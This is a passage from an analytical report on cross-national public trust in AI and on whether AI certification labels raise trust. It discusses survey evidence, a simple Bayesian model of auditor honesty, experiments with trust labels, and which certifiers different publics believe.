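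The most common answer, given by an average of 35% of respondents, was to be confident of none of the outcomes the survey asked about, while 22% were confident of five or six. More people expected services to improve (43%) than expected fair treatment (35%) or expected the government to keep their information safe (32%).

People who trusted their government were more optimistic about its use of AI. Countries with more trusting populations, however, were not reliably more optimistic than others. The OECD states both results in words and gives no figure for the size of either. They sound contradictory, but an invented example shows how they fit together:

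| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust institutions | 70% | 20% |
| Of those people, share who favour AI | 50% | 70% |
| Of everyone else, share who favour AI | 30% | 55% |
| Whole population in favour | 44% | 58% |

In country A, 70% of people trust institutions. Half of them support AI, as do 30% of the rest, so overall support is 44%. In country B, 20% trust institutions. Of these, 70% support AI, as do 55% of the rest, so overall support is 58%. In both countries, people who trust institutions are more likely to support AI than those who don't, by 20 percentage points in A and 15 in B. Overall support is still higher in B because even its distrustful residents are more likely to support AI than A's trusting ones.

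Concluding from the top and bottom rows alone that distrust makes people like AI would be an ecological fallacy, which means inferring how individuals behave from averages for whole populations. It would also be a mistake to expect a large rise in support for AI from building trust in government, even though trusting citizens favour AI more. Doubling the share of people in country B who trust their government, to 40%, would be an enormous achievement. Even if this trust is what makes people like AI, support would rise only from 58% to 61%.

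In this example, whatever makes B keener on AI must affect trusting and distrustful people alike. It could be a younger population, faster growth or more experience with the technology, and it may be unrelated to institutional trust.

The OECD's statistical analysis avoids the fallacy because it compares people within the same country. It also compares general trust with confidence in technology regulation, which the Melbourne model does not. Confidence in regulation had a clearly stronger link with optimism than trust in the national government or civil service did. People who expected their government to regulate new technologies appropriately were confident about 0.75 more of the six outcomes, on average, than otherwise similar people. One of the objections to the Melbourne model also applies here, because a person who expects AI to be regulated well will naturally expect it to be used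 well. But the result suggests that people keep their general trust in government somewhat separate from their confidence in its regulation of technology.

In Mexico, trust in government and confidence in its ability to regulate technology appear to differ widely. In the OECD survey, 55% of Mexicans thought that their government would regulate new technologies appropriately, almost the same as the 56% in Finland. Yet in the World Values Survey some years earlier, most Mexicans said they had no trust in their government. Opinion may have shifted since, but it could still be badly wrong to assume from the older figures that Mexicans would dismiss a government scheme for certifying AI. The OECD survey provides less evidence about most other low-trust countries. Brazil and Peru took part in the wider survey before it included the questions on government AI.

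Survey results also depend on how questions are worded. More than 40% of Norwegians were not confident in any of the six outcomes the OECD asked about, which places Norway among the more sceptical countries. But in the Melbourne survey, most Norwegians had at least moderate confidence in their government to use AI in the public interest. Norwegians may well trust their government's intentions but doubt that it will cut costs or keep their records safe.

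### Denmark and Romania

Lucau and colleagues chose Denmark and Romania because the two countries have the highest and lowest use of generative AI in the European Union. They also differ sharply in institutional trust. In the EU's own opinion survey, the Eurobarometer, of spring 2026, Denmark led by a wide margin on every institution:

| | Denmark | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the national government | 59% | 31% |
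| Trust the national parliament | 67% | 25% |
| Trust the legal system | 90% | 45% |
| Willing to trust AI (Melbourne survey) | 41% | 45% |

The gap in trust in government was similar in all four spring surveys from 2023 to 2026, so one bad year for Romanian politicians does not explain it. Romania leads in trust in AI by about four points, close to the margin of error for samples of a thousand. The researchers interpret the results as showing that the two countries trust AI about equally, perhaps with Romania slightly ahead. A smaller lead would disappear if the Melbourne survey had reached the same mix of people in both countries, because 56% of its Romanian respondents had degrees, against 45% of the Danes, and graduates tend to trust AI more.

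In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey that used a different question, 86% of Danes had a positive view of robots and AI at work, compared with only 55% of Romanians. Perhaps Danes expect their employers and unions to manage the change decently, while Romanians expect to lose their jobs. Or the result may differ from the Melbourne team's because the Eurobarometer does not rely on the online panels that team used, so different kinds of people answered. Either way, the claim that institutional trust makes no difference to attitudes to AI holds for only one of the two questions.

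The comparison is strong evidence against the idea that a country's trust in AI simply follows its trust in government, although two countries are too few to establish a general rule. Lucau and colleagues used national averages and published breakdowns, so their comparison doesn't show whether trusting Romanians like AI more than distrustful Romanians do, though the OECD and World Values Survey results make this likely.

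### Emerging economies are not all low-trust societies

The Melbourne survey's most discussed contrast is between rich and poorer countries. In the 17 countries that the International Monetary Fund classes as emerging economies, 57% of respondents were willing to trust AI, against 39% in advanced economies. Because this comparison groups countries by economic status rather than institutional trust, it does not by itself show that people in low-trust societies, or people with bad governments, welcome AI.

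But one classification is based on wealth and the other on confidence in institutions, which need not go together. The table below sorts the countries that Gillespie and colleagues single out for high or low confidence in the government to develop and use AI in the public's interests. The number after each country is the percentage willing to trust AI.

| | High confidence in government use of AI | Low confidence in government use of AI |
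|---|---|---|
| Emerging economies | India 76, China 68, United Arab Emirates 65, Saudi Arabia 62 | Hungary 54, Argentina 46, Colombia 45, Romania 45 |
| Advanced economies | Norway 54, Singapore 50 | Spain 51, Greece 46, United States 41, Italy 40, Slovenia 40, Ireland 38, Slovakia 36, Czech Republic 31, Japan 28 |

The simple averages are 68% for the emerging countries with high confidence in government and 48% for those with low confidence, compared with 52% and 39% for the advanced countries. Much of the enthusiasm for AI in "emerging economies" therefore comes from countries where people also report confidence in their government. The results for Argentina, Colombia and Romania are closer to those for Greece than to those for India.

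On this evidence, low-trust societies are neither especially keen on AI nor especially hostile to it, since Argentines and Colombians trust AI more than Swedes or Germans do. The sorting uses a question about governments and AI because that is what the Melbourne survey offers. This is a weakness, because people who like AI will tend to answer the question favourably.

Sorting countries by general trust in government, using the previous wave of the World Values Survey, would change some of their positions. China and Singapore would stay in the left-hand column. Brazil and Mexico, where 55% and 51% are willing to trust AI, would join the right-hand column and raise the emerging low-trust group to about 49%. Denmark, at 41%, would join Norway and Singapore and lower the advanced high-trust group to 48%, about level with the emerging low-trust group. Nigeria, where trust in AI is the highest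 in the survey, is not in the table, and its position depends on which institutions one asks about.

### Other explanations

If institutional trust does not explain why Indians trust AI so much more than Finns, the political system might. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared the Melbourne survey's national averages with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. People in more democratic countries tended to trust and accept AI less. Before any adjustment, countries five points higher on the index averaged about 0.9 points lower on the survey's seven-point trust scale. Accounting for the democracy score shrank the gap between emerging and advanced economies by 35 to 40%.

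Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live with opaque decisions by those in power get used to them, and so object less to a machine whose decisions cannot be explained. Results were similar when they used democracy scores from 2017, so the recent spread of AI is unlikely to have produced the pattern by weakening democracies. The pattern also held when they excluded China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

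For trust in AI, however, the link faded once the analysis accounted for national income, sample composition and people's knowledge of AI. A five-point difference in democracy then went with a difference of about 0.2 points in trust, too small to distinguish from chance. The links between democracy and both acceptance of AI and seeing it as trustworthy weakened but remained. The full analysis uses eleven predictors on only 47 national averages, so neither result is very secure. It also leaves out institutional trust, and democracy is no substitute for it. Norway and Argentina both hold free elections, but their citizens have very different opinions of their elected officials.

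Economic prospects are another possible explanation. In the Melbourne survey, 90% of people in emerging economies expected AI to bring benefits, compared with 79% in advanced ones. People in emerging economies were also more likely to have experienced or observed benefits already. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI fills bigger gaps in these economies. A program that reads medical scans is a convenience in a city with many radiologists, but it may offer the only second opinion where the nearest specialist is a day's journey away. People who have seen technology improve their lives may also expect more from new technology, which would be consistent with the importance of the science question in the World Values Survey.

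That account is plausible but hardly tested. Kiss and Rosa-García adjusted for how rich countries are, but not for how fast they have been growing. One group in the World Values Survey analysis, made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, also fits the account badly. The group had the highest approval of AI, at 66% of those with an opinion, despite a low average score on the science question. That figure leaves out people who had never heard of AI or would not answer, and Flanders and Nungsari note that this makes the remaining respondents more selective, particularly in Egypt and Indonesia. If the people left out would have been more suspicious of AI, approval in the full population would be lower.

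People may also trust AI because they use it. Regular use was more common in emerging economies than elsewhere (80% against 58%), and in the Melbourne data people who used AI more also trusted it more. But people could just as well use AI because they already trust it, and two other comparisons suggest that use alone does little to raise trust. In the 17 countries that the team had surveyed before, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67% in two years while trust in AI fell. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 48% of Danes surveyed in 2025 had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 18% of Romanians, who trust AI at least as much.

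The most important explanation for the extreme figures may be who answered the survey. University graduates made up 87% of the Melbourne survey's Indian sample and 78% of its Nigerian sample, but 35% of its Finnish one. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that online panels in emerging economies overrepresent educated, urban, young and well-off people. Across the whole survey, 52% of graduates were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% of other people. The gap by income was wider, with 69% of people with high incomes willing to trust AI and 32% of those with low incomes.

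Education alone cannot account for the difference between Finland and Nigeria. If graduates are 13 points more trusting, a graduate share 43 percentage points higher would add about 6 points to Nigeria's figure, but the gap is 54 points. The team also repeated its comparisons, adjusting for age and education, and found the same pattern. But these adjustments can only give more weight to people who answered, and Nigerians without degrees who belong to an online panel may resemble the panel's graduates more than they resemble a market trader who has never taken a survey on a phone.

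Romania illustrates how large this problem can be. In the Melbourne survey, Romanians used AI slightly more than Danes, at 62% against 57%. Eurostat's survey, which represents the whole population, ranked Romania last in the EU. The Melbourne question was broader, covering all kinds of AI, but that difference alone is unlikely to reverse the order of the countries. Lucau and colleagues report that among Romanians aged 25 to 64, 43% of those with higher education had used generative AI, compared with under 3% of those with little education. A panel with too few people from the second group will overstate AI use in the country.

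An AI certificate would most need to reach these people, because they are the least able to judge a system for themselves. They may also have the most reason to distrust officials. In the OECD's survey, people who worried about money or felt they might face discrimination trusted government less and expected less from its use of AI. Nigeria's 79% is best read as the view of educated city dwellers who are already online.

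## How a certificate changes what people believe

A certificate should change people's minds only as far as they think good systems get it more often than bad ones. A borrower whose bank advertises an audited credit tool usually can't be sure how strict or honest the auditor was, so how much the audit changes her mind depends on how suspicious she is.

### A simple model

The model below uses basic probability theory and invented numbers to illustrate how much a certificate can change people's beliefs. It does not describe any real auditor or country.

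Suppose the borrower thinks the tool is equally likely to be good or bad, and that the auditor is honest with probability h. An honest auditor passes good tools with probability a and bad ones with probability b, because even careful tests are sometimes wrong. A dishonest auditor passes every tool.

A good tool can pass because the auditor is honest and recognises its quality, which has probability ha, or because the auditor is dishonest, which has probability 1 − h. Its total chance of passing is ha + 1 − h. For a bad tool, the chance is hb + 1 − h. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, a pass multiplies the borrower's odds that the tool is good by

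(ha + 1 − h) / (hb + 1 − h)

Suppose an honest auditor certifies 90% of good tools and 20% of bad ones, while a dishonest auditor certifies every tool. Two borrowers each think a tool is equally likely to be good or bad before they learn that it has been certified. A borrower who is 90% sure that the auditor is honest multiplies her odds that the tool is good by 0.91/0.28, or 3.25, and now thinks it is good with probability 0.76. A borrower who gives the auditor only a 30% chance of being honest multiplies her odds by 0.97/0.76, or 1.28, and ends up at 0.56.

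| Belief that the auditor is honest (h) | Odds multiplied by | Belief that the tool is good, after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 3.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 2.11 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 1.28 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Small doubts about a trusted auditor can greatly weaken a pass, which loses almost half its effect when h falls from 1 to 0.7. An auditor with a bad reputation gains little by improving it slightly, since raising h from 0.3 to 0.5 adds only 0.05 to people's belief after a pass.

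Better testing does not solve the problem either. Suppose honest auditors never pass a bad tool, which makes b zero. The trusting borrower's belief after a pass rises from 0.76 to 0.90, but the suspicious borrower's rises only from 0.56 to 0.58, because her main doubt is whether the auditors are honest. In a country where people think auditors take bribes, a government that spends money on more rigorous tests would get safer tools but hardly any more trust.

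The audit must also cover what the borrower cares about. She may want to know whether the tool treats people in her district fairly. If the auditor checked only whether the bank stores data securely, fair and unfair tools pass about equally often, so a and b are nearly the same. She then learns little about fairness from the certificate, even if she trusts the auditor completely.

Only honest auditors fail tools in this model, so a good tool fails with probability h(1 − a) and a bad one with probability h(1 − b). The h cancels in the ratio of the two, leaving 0.1/0.8, or one eighth. After a fail, both borrowers therefore put the probability that the tool is good at 0.11. On these assumptions, people who distrust auditors should largely discount a pass but take a fail as seriously as anyone else does.

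A fail would also convince both borrowers that this auditor is honest, so they would fully trust its next pass. A long run of passes would make them less sure of its honesty. If tools are equally likely to be good or bad, an honest auditor would pass 55% of them, so it would pass five in a row only about 5% of the time, while a dishonest one always would. A borrower who began 90% sure of the auditor's honesty should be only 31% sure after five straight passes.

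The public mostly sees passes, because companies advertise their certificates and keep quiet about refusals. A graded label, like a traffic light, would make bad results visible too. Pfeuffer, in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, studied labels for data security and privacy in the hope that they would help people distrust products as well as trust them.

### When dishonest auditors fail people

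A corrupt inspector may pass bad products, but may also fail a good one until its maker pays, or fail a company because its owner supports the opposition. How people interpret a failing result therefore depends on what they think of the inspector.

The table compares three kinds of dishonest auditors, with the numbers for honest auditors unchanged. Each entry is the borrower's belief that the tool is good, updated from 0.50.

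| What a dishonest auditor does | Pass, h = 0.9 | Fail, h = 0.9 | Pass, h = 0.3 | Fail, h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Fails half of all tools at random, to punish or extort | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Passes all bad tools, and fails half of the good ones because their makers refuse to pay | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

If dishonest auditors issue some fails at random, a suspicious borrower will mostly discount a fail that would alarm a trusting one. A pass becomes slightly more convincing than before, because dishonest auditors no longer pass everyone.

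If good companies refuse to pay bribes and bad ones pay them, an audit result moves the two borrowers' opinions in opposite directions. The trusting borrower still thinks more of a tool that passed, but the suspicious one thinks less of it. She thinks more of a tool that failed, because she suspects its maker was too honest to pay. If a regulator banned the failed tool, her opinion of the tool would rise.

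Web seals, the marks that websites display to reassure visitors, can similarly make sceptical people trust a company less. *Why So Skeptical?* reports an online experiment with 757 participants in which scepticism about a seal made people suspect manipulation, mistrust the provider and feel less protected.

### Experiments with labels and seals

Real people do not think in terms of a and b. They may simply like an official-looking logo, or not notice it. A few experiments have tested how people react to labels on AI.

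*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) used a real label, the Digital Trust Label of the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. To get it, a company has to satisfy outside auditors on 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The study surveyed 302 people in Switzerland who matched the population in age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI in each. They then read about the label and rated the same two uses again as if the AI had it.

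Average trust rose by 9 points for the high-stakes uses, from 49 to 58, and by just under 7 points for the low-stakes uses, from 67 to 73. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8 and 5 points, respectively. The researchers concluded that labels work better when more is at stake, but the difference may be partly due to the higher initial trust in the low-stakes uses. If one treats the trust ratings as probabilities, which is a stretch, the label multiplied the odds of trust by about 1.4 in both cases.

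The design probably exaggerates the effect. No comparison group rated the AI twice without seeing a label. Between the two ratings, the researchers also asked participants whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, and 71% said it would. Those who said yes may have raised their second rating to be consistent.

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning who saw a label. They ran three experiments with fictional AI systems and a label they designed, and measured trust on seven-point scales. Some questions were about the system's competence and others about its goodwill and integrity.

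In the first experiment, 128 people, about two-thirds of them living in Germany, imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to evaluate applications. Those who saw the label rated the system 0.95 points higher on competence and 0.84 points higher on goodwill and integrity than those who did not. They were also more inclined to use it.

The second experiment added a more detailed label that listed the principles of trustworthy AI drawn up by a European Commission expert group. Among 232 people, again mostly in Germany, the simple label raised ratings of competence by 2.06 points and the detailed one by 2.63. In the model's terms, the detailed label may have done better because the list persuaded participants that the auditor had checked things that mattered to them.

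These effects are very large for a logo and some text, and the simple label's effect was twice as large as in the first experiment, even though the system was the same. Both experiments recruited volunteers through social media and direct messages, so differences in who took part could explain much of the change. Some answers also look careless. Ten participants in the second experiment gave Afghanistan as their country of residence, more than gave Belgium or Denmark, perhaps because it comes first in an alphabetical list.

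The third experiment is the most reliable. Its 846 participants, nearly all living in the United Kingdom, resembled the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. The detailed label raised average ratings of competence from 4.27 to 5.06 and intention to use the system from 3.40 to 4.04. The effects were about the same for choosing job applicants as for recommending music, so de Almeida and colleagues did not confirm the Swiss finding that labels matter more when the stakes are high.

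Each participant in this experiment also rated a second system, which had no label. Participants who saw a label on the other system rated the unlabelled one 0.30 points lower for competence than those who saw no labels. A certificate can therefore hurt companies that do not have one. The lower rating makes sense if the unlabelled system might have been refused a label, but it is hard on a small company that makes a good product and cannot afford an audit.

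In a preregistered online study, *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally did not affect how much participants trusted an AI system. Trust did increase among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

The table gives the results for competence where the researchers measured it separately. The last column shows each change divided by the standard deviation of people's ratings, which makes the scales comparable.

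| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Change in trust | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | 302 in Switzerland | Same people before and after reading about a label | 9 points of 100 (high stakes), 7 (low stakes) | About 0.3 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, first | 128, mostly in Germany | Label or no label | 0.95 on a seven-point scale | About 0.7 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second | 232, mostly in Germany | Simple or detailed label, or none | 2.06 (simple), 2.63 (detailed) | About 1.5 and 1.6 |
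| De Almeida and colleagues, third | 846, mostly in the UK | Detailed label, or a statement that the system has none | 0.79 | About 0.7 |
| Wischnewski and colleagues | Online participants | Effect of seals | None in general; an increase among those who trusted the issuer | |

### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is what participants thought of the issuer. In the large British experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told participants that the label came from a foundation that specialised in assessing AI, that a panel of experts had checked the system, and that the criteria came from a European Commission group. They did not name the foundation, so participants could not connect it with a past scandal. In the model, this amounts to telling people that h is high. The Swiss label also came from a non-profit foundation that used outside auditors. Where participants had real doubts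 about the issuer, the model predicts a smaller effect, which is easy to miss.

The comparisons also differed. In the British experiment, every system without a label came with a statement that it had not received one. Most real products carry no such statement, and it may have made people suspicious. If so, some of the 0.79-point difference could come from lower trust in the uncertified system rather than higher trust in the certified one.

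People may also fail to understand what a seal stands for. Participants in the study by Wischnewski and colleagues wanted verification of the AI system more than anything else from a seal, but they understood verification seals the least. The Swiss researchers found similar confusion in 12 interviews before their survey. Only two interviewees thought that the criterion "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected. One wanted the label to show how often the AI was right, but the label did not cover this. In the survey, 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI, so the auditors may not have checked what concerned many of the others.

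Of these results, the one from Wischnewski and colleagues fits the model best, because it concerns the model's central claim that a seal's effect depends on trust in the issuer. It is not conclusive, because people who trust an issuer may also be more trusting in general or know more about technology, and either could affect how they respond to a seal. The Swiss and British results are compatible with the model but barely test it. Neither study compared people who thought the issuer was honest with people who thought it was corrupt, so participants might have reacted the same way to any professional-looking logo.

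One British result suggests that participants were not reasoning very carefully about the audit. The label raised ratings of the system's goodwill and integrity, including whether it cared about the participant's well-being, by 0.94 points, at least as much as it raised ratings of competence. An expert panel can check whether software is accurate or secure, but its approval of a hiring tool is little evidence that the tool cares about anyone. More likely, the label created a good general impression, which raised ratings even for qualities the audit had not established. This effect is useful to governments that want people to like AI, but it is a risk for the public because a worthless label might create the same impression.

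### After people use the system

Most of these participants only imagined using AI. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, those who believed the system was certified trusted it more than the others did (average ratings of 3.53 and 3.19) and were a little less vigilant. After they had used it, the certificate no longer directly affected their trust, which depended most on how reliable the system had been.

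This is roughly what one would expect from people who learn from evidence, since a certificate is second-hand information and someone who has watched the system get answers right and wrong has better evidence. A certificate may also backfire. According to OwnYourAI, participants were more disappointed by an unreliable system if it was certified, and this lowered their trust.

But people cannot learn about every AI system by using it. A laboratory worker can compare the program's answers with the bacteria, but a borrower whom a credit tool turns down sees only the decision in her own case, so she has little chance to find out whether the tool is any good. In credit and hiring, the first impression a certificate makes, even a mistaken one, could last much longer than it did in this experiment.

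### What people say assurance would do

Survey results are far more encouraging than the experimental results. In the Melbourne survey, Gillespie and colleagues also asked people whether they would be "more willing to trust" an AI system if various safeguards, termed assurance mechanisms, were in place. On average, 83% said they would, ranging from 69% in Japan to 89% in Türkiye and Nigeria.

Most of the mechanisms involve no outside checker. The most popular, at 86%, was a right to refuse the use of one's data. Monitoring the system's accuracy, human power to override it, staff training and laws on responsible use each got 84%, and adherence to international AI standards got 83%. Assurance by an independent third party came last, at 74%. KPMG's commercial interest in assurance cannot explain this low ranking.

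The survey does not show that a certificate would raise trust among three-quarters of the public. It asked about a system that "is assured by an independent third party" without naming the third party, so respondents could picture one they believed in, perhaps a university or a foreign laboratory. They also did not have to judge whether it was really independent, because the question stipulated that it was. In the model, this wording sets h close to 1, and almost anyone should then be more willing to trust the system. A borrower in Buenos Aires could fully agree and still distrust a certificate from an agency run by the minister's cousin.

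"More willing" can also describe a very small change. A person who moves from completely unwilling to mostly unwilling has become more willing, though she still won't use the system. When Scharowski and colleagues asked participants in the Swiss experiment whether they preferred AI with or without a label, 81% chose AI with one, but the label raised the same participants' average trust by only 7 to 9 points out of 100. People can prefer a label without thinking it is very good, because they give up nothing by preferring it.

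Experimenters show participants the mark and explain it, but in real life people also have to notice it. Low public awareness of AI rules gives little reason to expect that they will. In the Melbourne survey, 83% of respondents did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China.

The demand for safeguards seems to reflect worry about AI at least as much as faith in those who would check it. People who are nervous about a technology want it checked, but they may not believe whoever checks it. In the 17 countries the team surveyed twice, the share who said assurance would make them more willing to trust AI rose from 72% in 2022 to 80% in 2024, while willingness to rely on AI fell. Finland had one of the largest increases and ended above 80%, although Finns are the least willing of all 47 nationalities to trust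 AI.

The high support for third-party checks in Türkiye and Nigeria is hard to interpret. It could mean that people there would welcome AI certificates, or that people who see a lot of bad enforcement know what good enforcement would be worth. Nigeria's result is also harder to interpret because most respondents there were graduates. The published percentages don't separate people who trust institutions from people who don't, so they don't show whether distrustful respondents supported third-party checks as much as the rest.

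### The missing experiments

The evidence that labels raise trust comes mainly from Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom, and it may not hold in Lima or Baghdad. Judging by their published descriptions, none of the label experiments above took place in a low-trust society. Researchers would have to show people a label in one to find out whether it raises trust there.

Repeating the experiment in Lima would not be enough. An unnamed foundation with a panel of experts might do well there too, because nobody in Lima has a grudge against it. The experiment would have to use a certifier that people could encounter, such as a ministry or a local audit firm, and ask participants how honest they thought it was before showing them the label.

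A study in a low-trust society would also have to be large. In the model, a pass raises belief by 0.26 when h is 0.9 and by 0.06 when h is 0.3. Halving an effect quadruples the number of participants needed to detect it, so detecting the second effect takes about 19 times as many people. De Almeida and colleagues planned their first experiment around 128 participants, enough to detect a medium-sized effect. If suspicion shrank that effect as much as it does in the model, a study in a low-trust society would need about 2,400. A smaller study could easily miss the effect and leave people thinking that certificates do not work there, when they do work a little.

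## Whose certificate is believed

In an experiment on AI certificates in Lima, the same label might win much more trust with a university's name on it than with a ministry's, because the more people doubt a certifier's honesty, the less its certificate can change their minds. A government that sets up AI assurance can do the checking itself or leave it to an independent regulator, audit firms, non-profits, universities, a body abroad, or the people the AI affects, and the public does not trust all of these equally.

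### Governments, firms and non-profits

In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch (2023) compared four kinds of certifier in an online experiment with 404 participants who resembled the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. All participants watched a short video about AI and read that a certifier would test AI systems against international standards from the OECD. Each participant considered only one kind of certifier and rated from 1 to 7 how much they would approve of it certifying eight uses of AI in health, safety, finance and social services.

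| Certifier | Average approval | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 | 1.25 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 | 1.42 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 | 1.72 |
| The company itself, declaring that it meets an industry standard | 4.17 | 1.76 |

The government's lead was statistically significant over the commercial auditor (about 0.4 standard deviations) and over self-declaration, but not over the non-governmental organisation. It appeared only in health and safety, and participants had no clear preference in finance or social services. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest this is because government agencies already regulate most of health and safety in the UK, so participants may have been responding more to the state's record as an inspector than to their opinion of the government.

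Audit firms did no better than companies that checked themselves. Blösser and Weihrauch think participants may not have understood the difference, although they were given an explanation of certification. If the public can't tell an outside audit from a company's own declaration, a company that pays for an audit gains no extra trust.

The researchers chose the UK as a hard test because its trust in government was the lowest in Europe in the surveys they used. But Britons who distrust their politicians may still expect inspectors to turn up and refuse bribes, so the result may not hold in countries where people expect inspectors to ask for bribes. The researchers also left out the names of real organisations because participants might already have opinions about them. An earlier pilot had given KPMG as an example of a commercial certifier. Removing the names makes the comparison between types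 of certifier fairer, but it leaves out the effect those opinions could have when a real certificate names the certifier.

American opinion looks different in polling cited by *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), where respondents preferred independent experts to company self-assessment and even to direct government testing. An older survey, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), found that Americans trusted technology companies and non-governmental organisations more than governments to manage AI. Americans may think less of government inspectors than Britons do, but the wording of the questions probably matters too. "Independent expert" sounds better than "commercial third party", though both could describe the same audit firm.

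### Universities and regulators

In the Melbourne survey, Gillespie and colleagues asked how much confidence people had in five kinds of organisation to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. The table shows the share of people with at least moderate confidence in each.

| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 85% | 88% |
| Healthcare institutions | 78% | 80% |
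| Big technology companies | 64% | 84% |
| Commercial organisations | 60% | 75% |
| National government | 58% | 65% |

Governments came last in both groups. In the 13 low-confidence countries listed earlier, including Argentina, Greece, Romania and the United States, at least half of respondents lacked confidence in their government. In emerging economies, far more people had confidence in big technology companies than in the government, so a promise from Google might reassure them more than a government certificate, though that would not show that the promise is more reliable.

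These figures make a university look like the obvious certifier, but the evidence is indirect. Zhang and Dafoe also found that Americans had more confidence in university researchers than in other institutions to develop AI. However, both surveys asked about developing and using AI rather than inspecting other people's AI, and none of the label experiments tested a university's seal. Universities may also owe some of their reputation to staying out of this kind of work. A university that certified credit tools would have to charge fees, fail some companies and perhaps defend itself in court. If the state funded it, a minister could also put pressure on it.

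Distrust of governments does not stop people from wanting them to regulate AI. Gillespie and colleagues listed five kinds of regulation, and most respondents supported every one:

- international laws: 76%
- joint regulation by industry, government and existing regulators: 71%
- the government or existing regulators: 69%
- the industry that develops or uses AI: 65%
- a dedicated, independent AI regulator: 64%

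The independent regulator came last, which is odd because it is the usual remedy where people distrust politicians. Perhaps respondents couldn't picture one, since few countries have one. A new regulator also has no record, good or bad, and people who distrust the president will want to know who appoints its director.

Respondents could agree with all five options at once, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This random variation let the researchers work out how much each feature made people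 more likely to pick a proposal.

In the seven countries combined, respondents preferred government rules to rules by technology firms by only about three percentage points, a quarter of the gap between safety and innovation. The preference came from respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US. Indians and South Africans had no preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. For AI in the workplace, respondents as a whole did not favour either.

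The Brazilian result is what one would expect where trust in government is low, and Lundgren and Tallberg connect it to research showing that people favour non-state alternatives where the state is less able to govern complex technology. The American result fits less well, because at least half of Americans lacked confidence in their government's use of AI, yet Americans still chose government over the firms. People can think badly of a government and still believe it over the alternatives. However, participants could choose between only two rule-makers, and they were asked who should write the rules rather than who should check that companies follow them.

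### Borrowing credibility from abroad

A government that its citizens distrust might ask a foreign body to audit AI instead. Whether this helps depends on how much people trust that body compared with their own government. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries about this.

According to Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, a median of 55% across the countries surveyed trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, ranging from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people, so a national certifier could lose some people's trust and gain others' when an election changes the government.

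In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. About four in ten Greeks trusted the EU, nearly twice as many as trusted Greece. At least 18% of Greeks therefore trusted the EU but not their own country to regulate AI, and a European certificate might persuade them where a Greek one would not. However, most Greeks did not say they trusted the EU, and it is not really foreign to them, since Greece is a member.

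Further away, the results are mixed. A third or fewer of people in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil trusted the EU on AI. In Nigeria and Kenya, most people trusted the EU, at least six in ten trusted the United States, and more people trusted China than distrusted it. A European certification mark might therefore be more widely believed in Nigeria than in Argentina.

A foreign mark can divide people even where average trust in the foreign regulator is good. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. A certificate with an American name on it might reassure some Turkish borrowers and put off others who would have ignored a Turkish one. People who were more enthusiastic about AI also tended to trust foreign regulators more. Among Greeks, 62% of those who were mainly excited about AI trusted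 the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. A European certificate would therefore be more convincing to Greeks who were already excited about AI than to those who were concerned about it.

Huang, Jia and Pan's *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) gives some idea of how distrustful people treat foreign alternatives. The study surveyed 405 people in mainland China, many of them students, who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Participants rated the Chinese model DeepSeek and the American ChatGPT on five-point scales for competence and for emotional trust, such as willingness to tell the system about their state of mind. They also rated their trust in the government's handling of AI, and the table compares people one standard deviation above and below the average on that measure.

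| Trust in government on AI | Competence: DeepSeek | Competence: ChatGPT | Emotional trust: DeepSeek | Emotional trust: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.25 |
| Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 3.11 |

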